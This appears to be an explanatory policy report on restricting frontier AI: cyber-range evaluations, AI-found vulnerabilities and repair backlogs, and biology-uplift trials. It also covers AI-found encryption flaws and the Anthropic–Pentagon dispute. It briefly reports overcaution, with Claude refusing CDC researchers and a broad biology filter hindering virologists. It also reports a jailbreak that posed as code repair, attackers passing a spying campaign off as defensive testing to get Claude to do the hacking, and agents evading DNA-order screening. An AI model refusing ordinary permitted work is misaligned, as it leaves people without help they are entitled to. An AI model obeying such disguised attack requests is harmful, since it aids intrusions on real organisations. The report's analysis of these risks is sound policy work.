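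Repair is hard to separate from discovery because a model has to understand a flaw to fix it. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that preceded the June order against Fable 5 was essentially a request for the model to fix the flaws in a codebase.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole attack by running them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

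A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial controls, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The designers had also built in a route to the goal, so a persistent model would eventually find something to exploit.

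AISI then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a harder range with no planted attack route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research and has separate systems for its offices, administrators and laboratories. The models started with access to a computer on the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

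GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, after an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

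The setup was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched it or responded. One Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach internal services without breaking in from outside, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could have got in without that error.

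But many companies have old equipment and forgotten accounts that Zero Energy lacked. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also warns against reading the result as proof that the models could break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

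These ranges test attacks on networks more than the discovery of flaws in widely used software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a more direct test of discovery, on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the most difficult category.

### What defenders have repaired

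The best results come from companies that fix their own products. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Hackaday reports that Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday credits AI bug hunting for the volume, but the published figures don't separate Mythos's contribution from that of other models.

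Defenders can also use a model's attacking skills on their own networks. One frontier model found a five-step attack on AISI's cloud systems that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI spent under £150 on that attack and under £1,000 on the whole project. Its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has a much weaker record. By May, Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, though only 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

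The gap between findings and fixes has since widened. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November and marked 217 of them as fixed. In the preceding eight weeks, the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it took these numbers from Anthropic's ledger.

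The ledger probably undercounts repairs. Anthropic says maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, and in September its dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when the ledger listed 202. The ledger also covers Anthropic's open-source work but not the flaws that partners found in their own software, so it can't show that Glasswing as a whole failed. Many of the findings are also minor or unconfirmed. Still, adding even several hundred missing repairs would barely change the result for open source.

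Anthropic has responded by sending more findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, through the scanning service it launched in October. This saves Anthropic time but leaves the volunteers to check the findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports because they were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

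### What attackers have done with AI

Attackers have used both hosted and open models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's account, Claude did most of the hands-on work after the attackers presented the task as defensive testing, and some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining didn't work. Anthropic noticed the campaign and closed the accounts.

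The attacks that CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 relied mainly on a DeepSeek model. From 17 October, a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike told reporters that about 140 were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That number includes organisations where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that an attack succeeded. For nine of them, CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after breaking in.

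The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a model hacking tools and divides the work among several AI agents. A human operator chose targets and gave instructions, and the agents did the work. CrowdStrike says human hackers typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but that copies still circulate.

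Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group was less impressed, calling the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers. He said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. His colleagues found an operation that automatically turns patches into attacks, which is consistent with his view because a person may still run the rest of the campaign.

These attackers apparently didn't need a frontier model. AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on "The Last Ones", and it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it came out. If Vapor Panda used a similar model, a mediocre model with good tools was enough to attack 200 organisations in under two weeks. In the nine confirmed cases, CrowdStrike describes stolen or guessed passwords, network scans and a backdoor, but doesn't mention newly discovered flaws.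 Limits on flaw-finding would do little against attacks of this kind. Better models could still make these attacks worse, since most of the techniques would work faster or more often.

### The repair race

How much a restriction helps depends largely on how long it keeps a capability from attackers and how long repairs take. Suppose defenders get a new model 120 days before attackers do, and both find the same flaw on their first day with it. Repair includes reporting the flaw, writing the patch and installing it.

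| Illustration | Repair takes 90 days | Repair takes 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders get the model 120 days early | Finished 30 days before attackers get the model | Exposed for 80 days |
| Both get the model on the same day | Exposed for 90 days | Exposed for 200 days |

Early access shortens the exposure for both defenders, but only the faster one avoids it altogether. The slower defender still has a vulnerable system for 80 days, and may think it is safe because somebody has already found the flaw.

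AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open models of mid-2026 trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and calls this head start "preparation time". Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then K3 had finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, but it was less reliable than Mythos Preview had been in April, so the real head start was somewhat longer than 111 days. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

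Repair times are harder to measure because each source covers only part of the process. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Installing patches takes longer. CyberScoop describes a study by the telecommunications company Verizon of more than 13,000 organisations, which took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Adding the two gives a rough total of 57 days, well within a 120-day head start.

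However, this leaves out the time a flaw waits before anyone reports it. Anthropic's list contained 23,019 suspected flaws on 22 May. By Garrity's count, fewer than 2,600 findings, including any added after that date, had been reported to maintainers or had dropped off the list by early September. So at least 20,000 had waited more than 100 days without a report. Some of these will be false alarms or trivial, but for the rest, most of a 120-day head start had passed before the maintainer knew about the flaw.

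It also leaves out organisations that don't finish patching. In Verizon's study, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. CPO Magazine notes that the data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-discovered flaws. Administrators now have far more patches to test and install, so the median may well have risen.

Extra time helps defenders less when flaws are reported faster than they can fix them. Suppose a volunteer project can fix 5 flaws a month but receives reports of 50. After a four-month head start, it has fixed 20 and has 180 left. Doubling the head start would let it fix 40, but the backlog would grow to 360 if reports kept arriving at the same rate.

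Publishing a patch starts a second race, between attackers and the people who haven't installed it. For flaws with a published proof of concept, CrowdStrike (2026) found that 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of publication. Organisations that take 43 days to patch cannot keep up. The US cybersecurity agency recently gave federal agencies three days to fix a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, and the NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours. A discovery programme could leave slow updaters worse off if it publishes patches for flaws that attackers would not otherwise have found.

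Attackers were already exploiting many flaws before defenders could patch them when the 2026 models arrived. Mandiant estimates that attackers began exploiting a flaw 63 days after its patch was released, on average, in 2018 and seven days before in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a tiny minority. Of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities given a public identification number in 2026 by mid-November, about 200 appear on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

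### How each side reads the evidence

Supporters of restriction can point to the speed of progress. Within eight months, AISI went from testing a model that sometimes took over a small, undefended network to testing two that took over a much better protected one every time. Companies such as Mozilla used their early access to fix hundreds of flaws before comparable open models existed. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had the same tool from the first day.

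Critics reply that restriction has delayed the ability more than it has reduced the danger. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and complains that Anthropic asks the public to trust it instead of releasing details. AISI's tests support a large gain in carrying out attacks, but he may be right that defenders could find many of the flaws with models they already have. Business customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for them in the spring. Anthropic attributes much of the difference from open source to these companies fixing their own code.

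The shortage of repairs weakens the claim that selected defenders make good use of their head start. It also weakens the case for wider access to discovery, which would send even more reports to maintainers who are already asking for fewer. Wider access would help most where the person who finds a flaw can also fix it. For volunteer projects, paying people to check reports and write patches would probably help more than either restricting or widening access.

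The danger of leaving a known flaw in a queue, and the value of finding it early, depend largely on how often attackers independently find the same flaws as defenders. If they rarely do, much of the work protects against attacks that would never have come. The OpenSSH developers say researchers have several times independently found security bugs that AI tools had already identified, and they now publish fixes more often instead of saving them up. Anthropic's ledger marked over 1,600 findings as duplicates in November, up from two in September; these were more than a fifth of the findings it had made public. Garrity takes this to mean that others found the flaws first, but they seem to have been mostly other defenders, and the rate for attackers could be quite different.

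VulnCheck emphasizes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly numbered vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic. This doesn't show that the flaws were harmless. About 0.2% of all the year's numbered vulnerabilities are on the government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, so one would expect roughly one among 442. The number would also be low if maintainers had repaired the dangerous flaws in time.

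Once disclosure is safe, Anthropic could resolve part of the dispute by publishing the dates when it found and reported each flaw and when the maintainer patched it. Its partners could do the same for their own products. Researchers could then check how many flaws attackers exploited between the report and the patch. Security companies that investigate break-ins could record which model the attackers used, whether it was hosted or open, and whether the attack required a previously unknown flaw. If most AI-assisted attacks keep using known flaws and weak passwords, restricting discovery protects defenders from a fairly small part of the danger.

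A fair comparison would need similar groups with and without early access. The organisations in Glasswing are mostly large and already good at security, so they would probably repair flaws faster than others whichever model they used. When a developer has more suitable open-source applicants than it can admit at once, it could choose at random which to admit first and compare how quickly the two groups repair their software. Exploitation is so rare that the trial would need a very large number of projects to detect a difference in attacks, but a difference in repair times could show up within months.

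## Whether dangerous research can be separated from useful research

A model looking for a software flaw can usually run the program to check whether the flaw is real. A scientific idea may take months of laboratory work to test, and until then nobody knows whether it is right, let alone whether it is dangerous. That uncertainty makes it harder for a developer to decide what its model should refuse.

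### What a model does for a researcher

A model can help a vaccine researcher in ways that would equally help someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous. Suppose the researcher wants to know why one strain of a virus infects more people than another. A model can read hundreds of papers and list the genetic differences between the strains, propose that one mutation helps the virus attach to human cells, and design an experiment to test this. Once the researcher has run the experiment, the model can help judge whether the result supports the hypothesis or comes from a contaminated sample.

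Screening works best when a user asks for a recipe. A classifier can recognise a request to make a known nerve agent, for example, and experts already agree that the substance is dangerous. Hypotheses are harder to screen because most are wrong, and nobody can tell which ones until somebody tests them. By then the model may already have helped. A developer that wants to stop the few dangerous ideas has to block a whole line of research, most of it harmless, or accept that some of those ideas will get through.

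Decades can pass between an idea and its harmful use. In 2022 the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard, using a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. Nobody could have screened Kani's theorem for this danger, because SIKE didn't exist yet.

### What novices gain

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with dual-use laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence,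 using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

The main question was how many people completed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Model users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but that difference could also be due to chance.

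Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. They estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced success by about a quarter, to 2.62. The researchers estimated an 85.5% probability that the models helped at least a little.

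The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core sequence. At the rate they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, helped fund the work but had no authority over its design.

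The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

Models help novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with or without models of about the same generation. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants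 reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information.

Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 a lack of practical skill held beginners back more than a lack of information did. That could change as models improve and people learn to use them better, or laboratories automate more of the manual work.

Amazon tested whether an unreleased model helped people with little training plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could cause at least 100 casualties (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). One group planned with the model, another planned with ordinary internet search, and a third made a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some of the model's instructions were rated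 as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. Amazon had a stake in the result because it was judging a model before release, and a good plan on paper may still fail in practice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but in one study it cites, models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks used as stand-ins for acquiring a bioweapon.

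### What experts gain, and where developers draw the line

Trained researchers may gain more from a model's help than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer and already have laboratory skills. There is little public evidence on this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1%. AI agents also beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments, automating laboratory work and evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. But these tests compare models with experts and don't measure how much an expert improves with a model's help.

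If skilled people gain the most from frontier models, giving verified researchers more access carries a risk, because the people who pass the checks could also do the most harm. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

Developers' thresholds treat basic and advanced users separately. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as a team with moderate resources and expert support, cause far more damage than past catastrophes like COVID-19. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced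 threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2.

Outsiders can't easily check that judgment. Researchers can test CB-1 with harmless stand-ins for known weapons, as Hong and colleagues did, but nobody can responsibly create a new weapon to find out whether a model helps. A developer therefore has to infer from related tasks and expert opinion whether its model has reached CB-2.

OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry resembles CB-1. Under the company's April 2025 definition, a model reaches this level if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. This fixed baseline has an advantage over marginal risk because a careless competitor's release can't make OpenAI's model look safer. The control group in Hong and colleagues' study had access to the internet but not to language models,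 which is close to that baseline.

Experts are also the most likely to notice safeguards such as Fable 5's broad biology filter, because a virologist's ordinary questions are much more like an attacker's than a schoolteacher's questions are.

### Restricting data and design tools instead

Some biosecurity researchers would rather restrict specialised tools than general models. Biological design tools, such as Evo 2, learn from genetic or protein sequences and can propose new ones. The Biosecurity Data Levels proposal would leave most biological data open but control access to the small part that links a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Developers would need permission to train a model on those data, but most biologists would be unaffected.

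Withholding dangerous data would be more precise than screening every question about viruses. But vaccine designers need some of the same data, and much of it is already public. Many design tools are open, so users can train them on whatever the developers left out. If a general model can operate a design tool for someone who lacks the skill to use it, restricting only one of the two may not be enough.

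Governments could also tighten the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which supporters of open models favour too. This would stop an attacker from buying the DNA, whether the idea came from a model or a textbook. The agents were able to evade such checks, so suppliers would probably have to improve them first.

### The encryption discoveries

Mathematics has no laboratory step to slow an attacker down. Much of the internet's encryption relies on problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. RSA, for example, would fail if someone found a fast way to find the prime factors of very large numbers. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do this, so in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published post-quantum standards meant to resist such machines. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

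In July 2026, Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to attack encryption methods. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the model found a previously unknown symmetry that weakened HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme. It also found an attack 200 to 800 times faster on a simplified research version of AES, a widely used cipher. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from NIST's evaluation, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), a blog post for a security company. Publication worked well here because the flaw became public before anyone depended on HAWK.

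On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the keys are long enough. Such a speedup needn't matter in practice. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one n¹⁰⁰, where n is the size of the key. At n = 100 the old attack takes about 10³⁰ steps and the new one 10²⁰⁰. The new attack becomes faster only when n approaches 1,000, where both take around 10³⁰⁰ steps, far too many to run.

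Anthropic's real algorithm is similarly impractical. Three researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR, which Anthropic supports financially, that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, which would take far more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, reached a similar conclusion but expects others to improve the attack (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the long-run security of the mathematics behind the two standards. The other three papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative.

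Two days later the US government issued two statements that seemed to conflict. The NSA said that recent discoveries by AI companies, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, and told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum standards. In a second statement, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use. Reuters, in a report carried by iTnews, could not reconcile the two.

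Both claims may be true, because a discovery could endanger secrets that must be kept for ten years without letting anyone break into a bank today. But the agencies published too little for outsiders to check this explanation.

That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to adopt the post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that his company had been briefed on "a big deal" and couldn't yet give all the details. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that when someone asked Prince which systems were affected, he advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was. These two methods protect much of the internet's traffic.

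Neither the government nor the companies disclosed what the discoveries were, who had made them or how practical an attack would be. A US official said the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from the one Anthropic published that week, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

There is a good case for this secrecy, because an attacker needs to know how an attack on RSA works and an organisation replacing RSA doesn't. Replacing RSA also makes sense despite Anthropic's papers. Companies that stopped upgrading would remain on older methods that take far fewer quantum resources to break, as Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, points out, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. The review group recommends combining two methods that rest on different mathematics,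 so that one discovery doesn't defeat both.

But the secret may have to last for years. The US deadline for federal agencies to migrate is 2030, and Britain's cyber agency wants organisations to finish their early migration by January 2031. Until then, a foreign agency could steal the discovery from a company or find it independently with a similar model. Secrecy can also only delay the day when spies learn to decrypt messages they have already recorded. And without details, a hospital can't judge whether to replace its equipment this month or wait for the next budget.

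### Restricting the model or the publication

Restricting what a model can do blocks both dangerous and useful results, including those nobody has thought of yet. Restricting publication instead lets researchers see a result before they decide whether to share it. This largely avoids the difficulty of screening hypotheses, because someone has already tested the idea. But it works only while few others can get the same result. If thousands of people can use a model that finds it, withholding the paper won't delay its spread for long.

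OpenAI did the opposite with most of its mathematics, sharing the results but not the model that produced them. The Next Web reports that on 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Hindustan Times, which dates the release to November, reports that OpenAI also promised $5 million for a Simons Foundation project that helps mathematicians check and develop AI results.

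Mathematicians could start checking and using hundreds of results at once because OpenAI didn't screen each one as cautiously as a code-breaking method. A proof in Lean shows that a theorem is true but doesn't show what people could do with it. Kani's theorem suggests that even a careful review of 722 manuscripts could miss one that later helps break a cipher. Anthropic's November papers were easier to judge because they dealt with encryption from the start, and Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing.

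By 2011, two teams of biologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Scientists had disagreed about whether H5N1 could spread this way among mammals. The experiments answered this important question but also showed how to make a more dangerous virus.

In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two studies on making bird flu spread between mammals, one led by Ron Fouchier and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, without the details that would let others repeat the work. The following month, flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to about a year. But officials found no workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists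 and health agencies that needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within a few months.

The December 2026 warning resembles the board's first proposal, since the public got the conclusion without the method. Withholding the method may work better this time, because defenders can act on the conclusion alone. Knowing that H5N1 could adapt to mammals was less useful to health agencies without the specific mutations, because they wanted to look for those in wild strains. The companies can also safely publish their method once people have replaced the weak encryption and the secrets it protected no longer matter, whereas instructions for a dangerous virus stay dangerous for as long as people remain vulnerable to it.

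### The scientists' case against limits

Cryptographers trust a method largely because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would make it more trustworthy. A model that refused this work would leave flaws for someone malicious to find. Failed attacks are useful too. *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, in The Free Press Journal, quotes experts who want AI companies to share what they tried, what withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent.

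Secrecy also leaves scientists guessing. Before Anthropic published its papers, a security engineer at the company posted a link to the review group's website without explanation, and rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks. Some experts said the lack of information caused undue panic.

Biologists can argue that limits on AI models are certain to slow useful research but may not prevent harm. A refusal delays a vaccine researcher today, while a trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to beginners from models without classifiers. This is a reasonable objection to broad limits on ordinary laboratory help. It is weaker against limits on the most dangerous topics, because the trial tested neither experts nor the models of 2026, and a single successful attack could do more harm than a great many delays.

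### What evidence would settle it

A trial with professional biologists would fill the largest gap in the evidence. Researchers could randomly assign them an unrestricted model, the same model with its public safeguards, or no model, and have all three groups work on a harmless project that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. Comparing the first and third groups would measure how much the unrestricted model helps experts, and comparing the first two would measure how much the safeguards hinder legitimate research.

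Somebody should also repeat the novice trial with current models and more people. If 6.6% of participants finish without a model, as in 2025, a trial needs roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Easier tasks would require fewer people but would reveal less about what a real attacker can do.

Researchers could test whether expert reviewers or classifiers can recognise a dangerous hypothesis in advance. They could give both a set of old research proposals, without the results, and measure how well each identifies the ones that led to alarming findings. Unpublished proposals from funders' archives would be best, since a model's training data may include the outcome of a famous experiment. If neither reviewers nor classifiers did much better than chance, it would make more sense to screen DNA orders, and results before publication, than to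 screen ideas.

For encryption, the companies could publish a digital fingerprint of each withheld paper now and the paper itself once most systems have changed their encryption. The fingerprint would not reveal the method, but it would later prove what the company knew and when. If outsiders found the same attack within a few months, that would be strong evidence that secrecy had gained defenders little time.

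## Limits on military and corporate decision support

Developers limit help with hacking and virology mainly to stop criminals and hostile states. An army or a large employer that wants advice is usually acting lawfully and can easily prove who it is, so checking its identity doesn't show whether it should get that advice. The army or employer may also be powerful enough to punish a developer that refuses.

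Decision support is software that helps people decide what to do. A model may only summarise surveillance reports for an intelligence officer or an employee's file for a manager. It may go further and recommend which target to strike or whom to dismiss, or even act itself, by releasing the weapon or sending the dismissal letter. These roles are hard to separate in practice, because a summary that omits an inconvenient fact can settle a decision, and an officer who approves a recommendation every few seconds exercises little judgment.

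### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts, by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

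The Pentagon had asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

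Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that month that the Pentagon did not want mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to local radio station WFMD. If so, the two sides disagreed less about any planned use than about who would decide on future uses.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander must know in advance what a tool will do. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No army would want to do that during an attack. The president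 also has an electoral mandate that Anthropic's managers lack.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier should be free to say what its product can't safely do. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that surveillance law hasn't caught up. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* gives his example of commercial data sets, which could allow mass surveillance without breaking any law. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the limits are hard to describe as a veto over military decisions.

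Tests could check the claim about weapons, and the Pentagon already tests each Claude model before using it. The claim about surveillance is a complaint about the law, which Congress could fix for every supplier at once. Anthropic's contract restricts only the government's use of Claude.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The statute before her defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this, since it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She also noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about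 their draft contract to say "I think we are very close here."

In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that this law requires no bad motive, and that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

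The majority relied on two incidents, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Lin's order gives a milder account of what appear to be the same incidents. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

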